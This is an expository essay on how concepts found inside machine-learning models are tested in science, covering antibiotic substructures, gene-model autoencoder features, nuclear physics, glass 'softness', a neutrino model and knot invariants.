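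A new marker also has to compete with blood tests for proteins. Thompson (2026) reports in *FDA approves first Alzheimer's blood test for Americans as young as 40* that the FDA cleared one such test, PrecivityAD2, in August 2026 for people aged 40 and over with cognitive symptoms. According to Global Neurology Academy, researchers had fixed the test's formula and cut-off in advance, then checked its results against amyloid scans in an independent group. The AUROC was 0.95, with an interval of 0.93 to 0.98.

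Fragment length could still be useful if it adds information that the proteins lack. The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades had an 89% success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and 97% with protein markers added. Those figures are for the full model, not the 11 measures. GEN also reports that Prima Mente is running Pleiades in SANDBOX, a study of patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease at 15 British sites. If the sites handle everyone's blood the same way before the diagnosis is known, SANDBOX could provide much of the evidence that data from the first 25 people could not provide.

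## Laboratory tests of antibiotic substructures and gene-model features

Goodfire could only observe DNA fragments that were already in people's blood. A chemist who suspects that one part of a molecule kills bacteria can instead test a version without that part, and a biologist can silence a gene and see what else changes. Such experiments avoid many confounders, including differences in how clinics handle blood, because the researchers decide which samples get the treatment. But an experiment tests a concept only if it changes what the concept is about.

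### From 12 million compounds to one class

Wong and Collins (2023), in *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics*, summarise their team's search for drugs against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes abscesses and sepsis. The team first tested in the laboratory whether each of 39,312 compounds stopped the bacterium growing and whether it killed three types of human cell. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. The networks then predicted the activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 other compounds. The team kept the 3,646 compounds (about 3 in every 10,000) that had high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, an unfamiliar structure and suitable chemistry for a drug.

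The concept here is a "rationale", a part of a molecule that accounts for much of the molecule's predicted activity. A search program repeatedly removes atoms and bonds and runs the network on what remains, to find a smaller piece that still scores high. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, used a similar kind of search to choose moves.

The team computed rationales for 380 of the filtered compounds and tested compounds from this group on bacteria. Wong and Collins say that the approach substantially raised the rate of true discoveries, but their summary gives no percentage. According to the full research article, published in *Nature* in 2024, the team tested 283 compounds, and the active ones were concentrated in the classes that the rationales had predicted.

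Two compounds with the same rationale worked against multidrug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA (methicillin-resistant *S. aureus*). Bacteria need a difference in acidity across their membrane to survive, and both compounds disrupt it. One of them also reduced MRSA in two mouse models, including a thigh infection that is hard to treat. Bacterial growth in a dish and infection levels in a mouse are both good outcome checks.

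### Whether the substructure is the reason

The mouse results confirm the network's prediction that the compound works. They are much weaker evidence that the highlighted part is what makes it work. The team gave the mice the whole compound, which would have cured them equally well even if the search had highlighted the wrong part.

The search tests the network and shows that the piece is enough to produce a high score, which is evidence that the network uses it. But another piece of the same molecule might also be enough, and the network may score isolated pieces unreliably if they are unlike the molecules in its training data.

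If the chosen compounds have a higher hit rate than random ones, the network is useful. Testing whether the rationales add anything requires comparing compounds that share a rationale with compounds that have equally high scores but no shared rationale. The concentration of active compounds in the predicted classes is evidence that the rationales do add something, provided that the scores were similar. Even then, molecules that share a large piece tend to resemble each other in other ways, such as acidity or solubility in fat.

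That concern is realistic because of how these compounds kill bacteria. Chemists know of many unrelated molecules that disrupt the acidity difference across a membrane, often by picking up protons on one side and releasing them on the other. Such molecules mainly need to be weakly acidic and soluble in fat. If the new compounds work this way, the right concept might be "weak acid that dissolves in membranes", and the shared piece would be one of many structures that fit it. The compounds' low toxicity to human cells counts somewhat against this idea, since a general membrane poison would probably harm those cells too. The networks can't settle the question because they learned from structures and growth measurements, with no information about what the compounds bind to. Wong and Collins describe them as "mechanism agnostic" for this reason.

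Close chemical relatives of the two compounds could distinguish the explanations:

| Compound to test | If the exact substructure matters | If only acidity and fat solubility matter |
|---|---|---|
| Same substructure, different remainder | Still active | Active only if both properties stay similar |
| One atom of the substructure changed, both properties kept similar | Activity falls sharply | Still active |
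| Unrelated structure with both properties similar | Probably inactive | Active |

The second row is the most informative because it changes the proposed cause and little else. It resembles the near misses in the chess study of motifs, where a single bad move spoiled an otherwise good line. It is also harder to do well, because changing an atom can stop a compound from entering the cell or make it break down sooner, and the team would have to measure those effects too. The result is also likely to be graded, with some parts of the substructure essential and others replaceable. The team would then need to redefine the concept around the essential parts.

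This matters little to a patient, who needs the drug to work and be safe, but it matters to a chemist designing the next drug, because the substructure is the part of the finding that would carry over to new molecules. The microbiologist Lynn Silver, commenting alongside the summary, thought the system might well improve the odds of finding new antibacterial classes compared with random screening. Her judgment concerns the yield of the search and would hold even if some of the rationales were wrong.

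### An atlas of features from two gene models

In the antibiotic study, an experiment confirmed the prediction but did not settle whether the concept was correct. Researchers have found thousands of plausible concepts in models of gene activity, but experiments have confirmed very few of them.

Geneformer and scGPT are networks trained on single-cell measurements to predict part of a cell's gene activity from the rest. Geneformer was trained on about 30 million cells and scGPT on about 33 million. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer of both models and catalogued the features.

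To label a feature, he took the 20 genes on which it was most active and looked for overlap with five databases of known biology. These list, for example, the genes involved in cell division or the proteins that bind to each other. Suppose there are $N$ genes in all and $K$ of them belong to some process. If the 20 genes were a random draw, the probability that at least $k$ of them belonged to the process would be

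$$P=\sum_{j=k}^{20}\frac{\binom{K}{j}\binom{N-K}{20-j}}{\binom{N}{20}}.$$

If 100 of the 2,000 genes belong to the process, one match would be expected by chance. Five or more would occur by chance about once in 400 draws. Because each feature is compared with many processes, Kendiukhov applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, as the retina researchers did.

| Test | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
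| Working features | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Features that match a database entry | 52.4% | 31.0% |
| Median effect of deleting a feature on its labelled genes, relative to other genes | 2.36 | 0.98 |
| Silenced regulators whose known targets matched the features that responded | 3 of 48 | Not tested |

About half of Geneformer's features correspond to something biologists have already named. One is most active on genes that cells use to divide, another on genes for copying and repairing DNA. These matches are too numerous to be luck, but the test compares them only with randomly chosen genes. Genes that work together tend to be active together, so any method that groups genes by shared activity would produce similar matches. The matches therefore show that the features are organised, but they don't show that the model has learned how one gene affects another.

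The third row comes from an experiment on the models in which Kendiukhov deleted 50 labelled features, one at a time, and measured how the output changed for the genes named in each label and for all other genes. In Geneformer, the output for the named genes typically changed more than twice as much. Some of that difference is expected because a feature is labelled by the genes on which it is most active, and deleting it affects those genes most directly. scGPT showed no difference, but that result is hard to interpret because Kendiukhov had not kept the original activity levels and had to set every gene to the same value.

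### Silencing genes

A transcription factor is a protein that turns other genes up or down. If factor A turns up genes B and C, all three will tend to be active in the same cells. A model trained only on undisturbed cells can learn this pattern, but it is hard to learn from it which gene controls the others. Silencing genes helps identify the one in control, because silencing A should reduce the activity of B and C, while silencing B should not affect A or C.

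Kendiukhov used data from leukaemia cells in which other researchers had silenced genes one at a time with CRISPRi, a technique that reduces a chosen gene's activity. He ran 20 cells for each of 100 silenced genes through Geneformer and recorded which features changed. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes, so the model's activations do reflect changes to the cell. For 48 of the genes, all transcription factors, he could also check whether the changed features were associated with the factor's known targets. This was true for only three (6%), far short of the study's target of 30%.

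The leukaemia cells might have been too uniform to reveal the relevant features. Kendiukhov therefore trained new autoencoders on a mixture of these cells and others from blood, kidney and lung, and the number of factors that passed rose to five of 48 in the best of four layers. None of the three factors that had passed before was among the five. Sets of three and five factors chosen at random from the 48 would have no factor in common about 71% of the time, so the passes may be luck. If each factor had a 5% chance of passing by accident, one would expect two or three to pass even if the features contained no information about regulation.

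Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer. He may be right, but other weaknesses in the experiment could produce the same failure. The known targets come from TRRUST, a database that he acknowledges contains only a fraction of the true relationships, and a factor's targets in another kind of cell may not respond in leukaemia cells. Silencing a gene also changed an average of only 2.5 features, which leaves few chances for a match. A useful control would skip the model and look for the known targets directly in the raw gene activity of the same cells. If the targets didn't show up there either, the failure would be weak evidence of a limitation in Geneformer. The atlas doesn't report this comparison.

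A second study by the same author, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), found a similar result with a different method. He deleted features, traced the effects through later layers of both models, and compared the implied effects on genes with gene-silencing data. The implied direction of change was correct 56.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. He interprets this as a sign that the models have learned which genes are active together rather than which genes control others.

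To get around incomplete databases, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, simulated cells with 128 genes using equations that specify which gene regulates which. They disturbed each gene in turn and trained a version of scGPT on the results. They then compared the genes that appeared to drive the network's predictions with the true regulatory links, and with those for networks whose weights were still partly or wholly random. The conclusions depended strongly on which list of regulatory links they took as correct, what baseline they used and what they counted as chance performance. Researchers who work with real cells have to make the same choices without knowing the true links, so a single figure like three in 48 should be interpreted cautiously.

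### What a database match rewards

Databases are an attractive way to validate features because they are free and cover thousands of processes at once. But a feature can match an entry only if somebody has already discovered and recorded what it represents. A feature that represents unknown biology will therefore fail to match, just like one that represents nothing.

In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (2025), Claye, Marschall and colleagues studied scGPT and a smaller model, scVI, and measured how large the gaps are. The list of biological processes they used had no entry for 5,113 of the 8,000 genes that scVI reads. They call this a "streetlight effect", after the man who looks for his lost keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

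Claye and colleagues also asked an immunologist to interpret 20 randomly chosen autoencoder features and 20 single neurons from each model, without saying which were which. The features were easier to interpret than the neurons, but nearly half of the features remained unexplained by either the immunologist or the database. Claye and colleagues suggest that some of these may lie beyond current knowledge. Others may be meaningless, and the databases provide no way to distinguish the two.

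Even when the immunologist and the database both provided a label, the labels could differ. The immunologist identified one feature as plasmacytoid dendritic cells, a rare type of immune cell, but noted that some of the genes didn't fit. The database match for the same genes was "positive regulation of immune response". Both descriptions could be true, but they lead to different predictions about which cells will activate the feature.

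A match can also be misleading. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), one of the most influential Geneformer features is labelled "Herpes simplex infection". The cells came from a leukaemia line, and nothing suggests they were infected. More likely, the database's herpes entry includes many genes that cells also use for other purposes.

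Automatic labelling can hide these problems. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), agents based on GPT-5 wrote detailed biological descriptions for all 16,384 features of a protein model. That perfect completion rate is suspicious, because a human expert and a database together left nearly half of a sample of gene-model features unlabelled. Protein features may be easier to describe, but a labeller that always produces a description does not show which features have no biological meaning.

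A simple control is to apply the same labelling rule to an untrained autoencoder. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model that predicts protein structures, reports that 13.7% of its features passed the rule, compared with 1.1% for the untrained autoencoder. Most of the matches are therefore not due to chance, even though the rule searches more than 9,000 possible labels. The control doesn't help validate the other 86% of features, where any new concepts would be.

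Some researchers test the method on known discoveries instead. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on an image model without giving them any information about anatomy. Some features matched the parts of fish, and others matched the wing markings that experts use to distinguish butterfly subspecies that mimic one another. Beattie and colleagues chose known traits because there are no reference answers for new ones, and they leave finding unknown traits to future work. Recovering known physical laws from data is a similar test. Success shows that the method can find real things, which is a reason to take its unfamiliar results seriously, but each of those results still needs its own test.

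### Turning a label into a prediction

Jedryszek and Crook (2026) offer a better way to use databases in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. Boltz-1 predicts the shapes of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. For each feature, a language model wrote a one-sentence description from examples, such as "fires on zinc-coordination residues", meaning amino acids that hold a zinc atom in place. The researchers then worked out what each description implied about proteins in general and checked those implications against recorded annotations.

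Jedryszek and Crook split each description into two claims. One was about the type of amino acid, and all 17 of these held up, which is unsurprising because the language model had seen the highlighted amino acids. The other was about the amino acid's context, such as whether it binds zinc. Histidine and cysteine usually hold the zinc, so a feature that responded to every histidine would seem to detect zinc sites even if it ignored zinc. They therefore compared zinc-binding histidines and cysteines only with other histidines and cysteines. In this stricter test, 11 of 16 context claims held up. Leaving out the proteins that the language model had seen changed none of the verdicts.

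One feature responded to the histidine in a three-part sequence found in many kinases, a family of enzymes. It detected nine of the 23 examples in the collection, and within those proteins it responded to no other histidine. A test this specific could easily have failed, but it relies on recorded annotations, so it can confirm only concepts that biologists have already catalogued. Jedryszek and Crook note that claims beyond the annotations may need laboratory experiments, and they leave open whether Boltz-1 uses the features.

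### Several concepts, one result

Philosophers of science call a theory underdetermined when the evidence fits it and its rivals equally well. The mouse experiment leaves the role of the antibiotic substructure underdetermined, and a database match that fits both "dendritic cell" and "immune response" does the same for the meaning of a gene-model feature. Repeating the same experiment with more mice or cells doesn't help, because all the rival theories predict the same result. Distinguishing them requires a case where their predictions differ, such as a histidine that doesn't bind zinc or a molecule with one atom changed.

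The cause of a failed test is also underdetermined. The poor result with silenced genes could mean that Geneformer hasn't learned gene regulation, that the autoencoder didn't capture it, that TRRUST is incomplete or that 20 cells were too few. Each experiment tests a concept together with the assumptions needed to run it, so the missing control on raw gene activity matters a lot.

Laboratories can test only a few candidates, so the rule for choosing them partly determines what they can find. The antibiotic team filtered for unfamiliar structures, which excluded some likely successes but made it possible to find a new class. Many interpretability studies do the opposite and pick features that already have labels. In earlier work, Kendiukhov traced the effects of only 30 heavily labelled features per layer. When he later traced all 4,065 active features in one layer of Geneformer, eight of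 the 20 with the most connections to later features had no label. Kendiukhov calls this "annotation bias". The most connected features were labelled about as often as the rest, so a label doesn't indicate how important a feature is in the model, and choosing by label would have excluded those eight.

Other reasonable filters also have drawbacks. Features that reappear when one retrains the autoencoder seem more trustworthy, and Jedryszek and Crook found that they passed their language model's test for a recognisable pattern much more often. But keeping only those features would have discarded four of the five that responded to functional sites, including the one for kinases. The language model's test was also biased. A rule based only on amino acid types did slightly better than the language model and passed 16 of the same 17 features, so the test mostly favoured features that respond to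 a single type of amino acid.

The third most connected feature in Kendiukhov's list has 1,951 connections and no label, which makes it a reasonable candidate for laboratory testing. Researchers could delete it from Geneformer and list the genes whose predicted activity changed most. They could then silence the genes on which the feature is most active, in a cell type that was not used to find the feature, and see whether the listed genes responded. For comparison, they would make a second list from ordinary correlations in gene activity. If the feature's list predicted the response no better than the correlation list, biologists could have learned as much without the model.

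## Physics concepts tested by the laws they enter

The unlabelled Geneformer feature would need a laboratory test because biologists have few exact laws to check it against. Physicists have many such laws and can look for them inside a network. They can also check whether a new quantity a machine has found obeys a simple law of its own.

### Known nuclear physics inside a network

An atomic nucleus contains $Z$ protons and $N$ neutrons, and its binding energy $E$ is the energy needed to pull them all apart. A formula from 1935 treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid. With $A=Z+N$, it gives

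$$E=a_VA-a_SA^{2/3}-a_C\frac{Z(Z-1)}{A^{1/3}}-a_A\frac{(N-Z)^2}{A}+\delta(N,Z).$$

The first term grows with the volume of the drop. The next three subtract energy to account for the fewer neighbours of particles at the surface, the electrical repulsion between protons, and any imbalance between the numbers of protons and neutrons. The pairing term $\delta$ is positive when $Z$ and $N$ are both even, negative when both are odd, and zero otherwise.

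Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained a network on 3,363 nuclei to predict binding energy and several other properties from $Z$ and $N$. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 51 comes after 50. The researchers then compared the principal components of the last hidden layer, the directions along which its activations vary most, with the terms of known theory.

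Three components matched well. The largest rises steadily with $Z$ and $N$, like the volume term. A smaller one alternates between even and odd numbers, like the pairing term. Another has a staircase pattern that appears in a later correction to the 1935 formula. Nuclei are unusually stable when $Z$ or $N$ is a "magic number" such as 20, 50 or 82, which physicists explain by supposing that protons and neutrons fill successive shells.

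The match to the volume term is weaker evidence than the matches to the pairing and shell patterns, which are much more distinctive. If mass numbers are spread evenly, $A$ and $A^{2/3}$ have a correlation of 0.99, so a component that resembles the volume term will resemble the surface term about as closely. The paper's examples include no match for the surface or repulsion terms, and the evidence for the imbalance term is indirect.

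That evidence comes from a helix that Kitouni and colleagues found when they plotted the network's internal representations of successive neutron numbers. The representations of proton numbers also formed a helix. Lengthening the helix shifted the predicted energies much as a larger volume term would, and widening it changed them roughly as a larger imbalance term would, so the network uses the helix. But no helix appeared in a network trained without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and that network predicted somewhat comparably. The shape is therefore partly a product of the training method, and someone who didn't know nuclear theory could easily have announced it as a discovery about nuclei.

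### What rediscovery shows about the rest of the network

As with the butterfly markings, recovering a known concept shows that the method can find real ones, but it doesn't validate the network's other components. If principal components had shown no trace of pairing in a network that predicts binding energies well, there would be little reason to trust them to reveal anything unfamiliar.

Kitouni and colleagues found the matches by measuring similarity to known terms. Like a database match, this can't confirm anything new. Known terms also tend to be large, since physicists noticed the large effects first, so anything new is likely to be in the small errors that those terms leave, mixed with artifacts of the network. Some of the data are estimates that physicists made from trends among neighbouring nuclei, rather than measurements, so a regularity in those errors could come from how physicists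 make estimates.

The staircase is the most encouraging result, because a physicist who knew only the 1935 formula could have noticed it and then checked whether nuclei at the steps are more stable. In a fairer, blind test of the method, researchers could mix components from this network with components from networks trained on scrambled energies, and ask people who don't know the theory to pick out the real patterns.

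Kitouni and colleagues also searched for short formulas that reproduce two of the components, and combined them into a new formula for binding energy. Its typical error was about 4,600 keV (a unit of energy), compared with 8,000 for the 1935 liquid-drop formula. But it contains the terms $\sin(0.25-0.13N+0.2Z)$ and $0.97^N$, which nobody has derived from the forces in a nucleus, and the researchers concede that it is less interpretable. A physicist can't use it to work out anything beyond binding energy, whereas the shell theory also explains why the magic numbers have the values they do.

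### A classifier's output becomes a physical quantity

When a liquid cools quickly enough, it can flow more and more slowly until it becomes a glass instead of crystallising. The arrangement of its particles hardly seems to change, and physicists had long struggled to find anything in that arrangement that predicts which particles will move next.

Cubuk, Schoenholz and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying structural flow defects in disordered solids using machine learning methods*, trained a classifier to identify particles that were about to rearrange, meaning that they would soon shift relative to their neighbours. They described each particle's surroundings with 160 numbers, such as how many neighbours it has at a given distance, and labelled it "soft" if it was about to rearrange and "hard" if not. The classifier found the flat boundary that best separated the two groups. In an experiment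 that compressed pillars of small plastic cylinders, it marked 21% of the particles as soft, and these accounted for 80% of the rearrangements.

The method predicted well but had not yet produced a physical concept. *Disentangling defects and sound modes in disordered solids* (2015) said that it "does not yet provide strong physical insight".

Schoenholz, Cubuk and colleagues (2015), in *A structural approach to relaxation in glassy liquids*, turned the label into a quantity. If $F_i$ is the list of numbers describing the surroundings of particle $i$, its softness is its signed distance from the boundary,

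$$S_i=w\cdot F_i-b,$$

where $w$ is a direction of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary and $b$ sets the boundary's position. Softness is positive on the soft side and negative on the hard side. The formula resembles the score from a concept vector, except that $w$ is a direction among measurements of the material and not among a network's activations.

In a simulated mixture of 10,000 particles, 90% of those about to rearrange had positive softness. The idea was not entirely new, because physicists already suspected that a tightly caged particle moves less. Two of the measurements, both of how crowded the nearest neighbours are, gave 77% accuracy alone.

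### The law and a worked example

Schoenholz and colleagues next grouped particles by softness and measured the share of each group that was rearranging at a given moment. At each softness, that share followed an Arrhenius law, the rule that describes how many chemical reactions speed up with temperature:

$$P_R(S)=\exp\left(\Sigma(S)-\frac{\Delta E(S)}{T}\right),$$

$$\Delta E(S)=e_0-e_1S,\qquad \Sigma(S)=\Sigma_0-\Sigma_1S.$$

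Here $T$ is temperature, $\Delta E$ is the energy barrier a particle must cross, and the entropy term $\Sigma$ roughly reflects how many ways the particle can cross it. Both $\Delta E$ and $\Sigma$ are approximately linear in $S$.

Schoenholz (2017), in *Combining Machine Learning and Physics to Understand Glassy Systems*, gives the values $e_0=7.50$, $e_1=0.90$, $\Sigma_0=8.70$ and $\Sigma_1=1.1$, in the simulation's own units. A soft particle with $S=2$ then has a barrier of $7.50-1.80=5.70$ and an entropy term of $8.70-2.20=6.50$. At $T=0.47$ its chance of rearranging is $\exp(6.50-5.70/0.47)$, or about 0.36%. The same calculation for a hard particle and for a warmer liquid gives:

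| Temperature | Soft particle ($S=2$) | Hard particle ($S=-2$) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.36% | 0.014% | 26 |
| 0.70 | 19% | 9% | 2.1 |

Softness matters less as the liquid warms, and at $T_0=e_1/\Sigma_1$ it stops mattering. These rounded values put $T_0$ at 0.82, while Schoenholz gives 0.86.

### Why the law is more than another accurate prediction

The classifier learned from yes-or-no labels at a single low temperature. The labels contained no information about energy barriers, and training would have worked just as well if the rearrangement rates had followed some complicated curve. The liquid as a whole slows more steeply on cooling than an Arrhenius law would give, but particles of similar softness do follow one. The liquid's average softness falls as it cools, which raises the average barrier and partly explains the steeper slowdown.

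The law also made predictions that could have failed. At four densities, $T_0$ agreed with other researchers' earlier measurements of the temperature at which glassy behaviour begins. In *The Relationship Between Local Structure and Relaxation in Out-of-Equilibrium Glassy Systems*, Schoenholz, Cubuk and colleagues (2016) then found that the law fitted between temperatures of 0.47 and 0.70 still held at 0.35, well inside the glass. At 0.40, it held equally well for glasses whose ages differed more than a thousandfold.

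A signal that only correlated with movement in the training data would be unlikely to give the right onset temperature or to keep working in an ageing glass. In terms of construct validity, these results connected softness to other measurable quantities, and those connections could have turned out wrong.

Flexible definitions can still make a law look more impressive than it is. The scale of softness is arbitrary. Replacing $S$ with $2S+3$ would keep the energy and entropy terms linear in softness and leave every prediction unchanged, but replacing it with $S^3$ would make both terms nonlinear. Their linearity therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. The Arrhenius law at each softness does not depend on that choice, because relabelling the groups leaves the same particles in them.

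Researchers also have to decide how far a particle must move before it counts as rearranging, and Schoenholz and colleagues found that changing this cutoff shifts the energy barriers. If they had tried dozens of definitions until one produced a law, the law would mean little. However, they report that other reasonable choices gave much the same results. The onset temperatures are also reassuring because other researchers had measured them.

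### When several sets of variables fit equally well

A law can also hold for more than one variable, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) show in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*. They trained a network to predict the next frames of videos of moving objects, estimated the smallest number of variables that could describe each object's state, and trained a second network to compress the first one's activations into that many variables.

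A double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from another, needs four variables, usually the angle and angular velocity of each arm. Columbia Engineering (2022) reports that the program estimated 4.7. Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, here four, because positions and velocities come in pairs. Ordinary rounding would have given five, so the count relied on some knowledge of physics.

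Each time the researchers restarted the program, it produced the same number of variables but different ones. For the double pendulum, two of the four variables loosely matched the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but could not identify them. Another small network could estimate both the angles and the velocities from all four variables together, so the velocity information was present but mixed up among them.

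A single pendulum shows why prediction can't settle the matter. In suitable units, its angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$ obey

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\omega,\qquad \frac{d\omega}{dt}=-\sin\theta.$$

Now describe the same pendulum by $u=\theta+\omega$ and $v=\theta-\omega$. Anyone who knows $u$ and $v$ can recover the angle and velocity, so the new pair predicts the motion equally well. But its equations are longer:

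$$\frac{du}{dt}=\frac{u-v}{2}-\sin\frac{u+v}{2},\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=\frac{u-v}{2}+\sin\frac{u+v}{2}.$$

The usual pair of variables is preferable because it is simpler. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) adds a requirement that the variables change smoothly, which excludes some awkward sets, but $u$ and $v$ would meet it.

The Arrhenius law leaves a similar choice open in glasses. Ridout, Tah and Liu (2023), in *Building a "trap model" of glassy dynamics from a local structural predictor*, write of this Arrhenius behavior that "any reasonable local predictor should have this property". This is a notable concession because Liu helped develop softness. Softness's fit to the law is good evidence that a particle's surroundings set its energy barrier, but much weaker evidence that softness is the best measure of those surroundings. The law might still help to compare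 rival measures. If particles with the same score had very different barriers, their combined rate would usually depart from the law, so a better measure should follow it more closely.

### How softness has fared

Softness has also produced negative results. Particles near the free surface of a thin polymer film move more easily than those inside, but Schoenholz reported that local structure contributed little to this difference. He also warned that the Arrhenius law might fail at temperatures lower than simulations could then reach.

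*Fragility in Glassy Liquids* (2022) used softness to explain why some liquids slow down more sharply than others as they cool. Ridout and colleagues tested a simple model in which each particle's softness changes independently of its neighbours'. For one family of simulated liquids, the model correctly predicted that denser liquids slow down more sharply, but it underestimated how sharply at every density. It overestimated the sharpness in the mixture used for the original law, and it failed to reproduce how softness changes as a glass ages. A theory of glasses would therefore need to explain how one particle's movement changes the softness of others, which the Arrhenius law does not cover.

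Many researchers have competed to predict how far each particle will tend to move. According to *Improving the prediction of glassy dynamics by pinpointing the local cage* (2023), a graph neural network was the most accurate method at first, but linear regression later rivalled it by using better descriptions of each particle's surroundings. *Comparing machine learning techniques for predicting glassy dynamics* (2022) found little difference between simple and complex methods, and concluded that the information in the measurements limited accuracy. That supports the original choice of a flat boundary, which is easy to interpret, but it doesn't make softness the only candidate.

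Physicists still cite the softness papers, for instance in *Theories of the Glass Transition Based on Local Excitations* (2026). They are also still looking for better variables. *Revealing the growth of structural length in glass-forming liquids* (November 2026) looks for important structure without using any data on how the particles move.

### A neutrino model with an unnamed direction

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, August 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a network that estimates where neutrinos came from, based on flashes of light recorded by IceCube, a detector buried in Antarctic ice. The researchers used simulated events, so they knew each neutrino's true direction.

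Their clearest feature responds to bright events that probably contain little noise. On new data, it separated these events from dim, noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.91, and still scored 0.79 after they matched the events for brightness, number of light pulses and direction. Similar features appeared when they retrained the autoencoder three times, though one of the three failed part of the validation. But deleting the feature changed the average error in the predicted direction by only 0.03 degrees, about the same as deleting an unrelated feature.

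The researchers then trained a second output on the same activations to predict how large the error in direction would be. Deleting the bright-event feature raised this predicted error by roughly a third. The feature was therefore irrelevant to predicting the direction but important to predicting the error, so whether a model uses a concept can only be judged for a specific task.

The new output was also useful for selecting events. Keeping the 20% of events with the smallest predicted errors reduced the median error from 51.3 degrees to 3.2, whereas choosing by the best single detector measurement reduced it only to 20.2. A simple linear model trained on the same activations did equally well, so the improvement came from information in the activations and did not depend on anyone naming a feature.

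The output that predicts direction is most sensitive to a different direction in the activations, which matches no physical quantity the researchers tested. This activation direction accounts for 98% of the total sensitivity across all events but almost none for the typical event, so it probably matters a great deal in a minority of cases. Physicists could run simulations that vary the neutrino's energy or the clarity of the ice one at a time, and see whether the activations shift along this direction according to a simple rule. If the rule also held for energies and ice conditions left out of the fit, it would give the direction a physical meaning, as the Arrhenius law did for softness.

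## A new knot invariant, certified by proof

Physicists tested the Arrhenius law for softness at temperatures they could simulate, and it may fail at others. A mathematical proof has no such limit, because it covers every case of the statement, even when there are infinitely many. In knot theory, researchers proved a law about a quantity they had found with the help of a neural network. An earlier version of the law was false, although it had agreed with very large data sets.

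A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Two knots count as the same if one can be deformed into the other without cutting the string or passing it through itself. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same under these deformations. Some invariants come from algebra and others from geometry. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues looked for an undiscovered relation between the two kinds. The team included researchers from the AI company DeepMind and mathematicians from Oxford and Sydney.

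### The signature

They chose the signature as the algebraic invariant. To calculate it, one finds a two-sided surface whose edge is the knot and picks basic loops on the surface from which all its other loops can be built. One then pushes each loop slightly off the surface and counts how many times it winds around each of the original loops. The counts form a matrix $V$. The signature $\sigma$ is the number of positive eigenvalues of $V+V^T$ minus the number of negative ones.

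For the trefoil, the simplest knot, two loops are enough:

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad V+V^T=\begin{pmatrix}-2&1\\1&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so the signature is −2. The mirror image of the trefoil has signature 2. A different surface would give a different matrix but the same signature. The signature of a knot is always even.

The signature also limits which surfaces can have the knot as their edge, even if they extend into a fourth dimension. Murasugi proved in 1965 that such a surface must have at least $|\sigma|/2$ holes of the kind a doughnut has, according to slides by Marc Lackenby, one of the Oxford mathematicians. A surface for the trefoil therefore needs at least one.

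### The natural slope

The geometric invariants describe the space around the knot. For most knots, this space has exactly one hyperbolic geometry, a uniformly curved geometry in which straight lines that start out parallel spread apart. Craven, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants*, note that all but 32 of the 1,701,936 knots with up to 16 crossings are hyperbolic. Because the geometry is unique, the volume and lengths measured in it are properties of the knot.

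Close to the knot, the space narrows into an endless tube called the cusp. The cross-section of the tube is a flat torus, which is a parallelogram with its opposite sides glued together. One side is the meridian, a loop that circles the knot like a ring on a finger. The other is the longitude, which runs once along the knot without, on balance, winding around it. We can write each side as a complex number that gives its length and direction. If we turn the parallelogram so that the longitude lies along the real axis, the longitude is a real number $\lambda$ and the meridian is $\mu=\mu_r+i\mu_i$. The natural slope of a knot $K$ is

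$$\text{slope}(K)=\operatorname{Re}\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right)=\frac{\lambda\mu_r}{\mu_r^2+\mu_i^2}.$$

A straight path that leaves the meridian at right angles eventually meets it again. By then it has covered one longitude minus some multiple $s$ of the meridian, or $\lambda-s\mu$. This path is perpendicular to $\mu$, so $\lambda/\mu-s$ has no real part, and $s$ is the natural slope. The slope is zero for a rectangle and grows as the parallelogram becomes more skewed.

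The five-crossing knot $5_2$ has $\lambda\approx4.47$ and $\mu\approx0.74+0.88i$, which gives a slope of about 2.5. Its signature is 2, and twice that is 4, about 1.5 more than the slope. For the mirror image, the slope and signature both change sign. The figure-eight knot is identical to its mirror image, so both must be zero.

### What the network contributed

According to Lackenby's slides, the team used 2.7 million knots. About 1.7 million came from a census of knots with up to 16 crossings, and the other million were random knots with up to 80 crossings. Specialised software calculated each knot's signature, so the values did not depend on the network or on anyone's opinion.

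The network predicted each knot's signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. On knots it had not seen, it was right 78% of the time, compared with a baseline of 25%. It was never wrong by more than 2, the smallest error possible when every signature is even. This was good evidence that the measurements and the signature were related, but it didn't show how.

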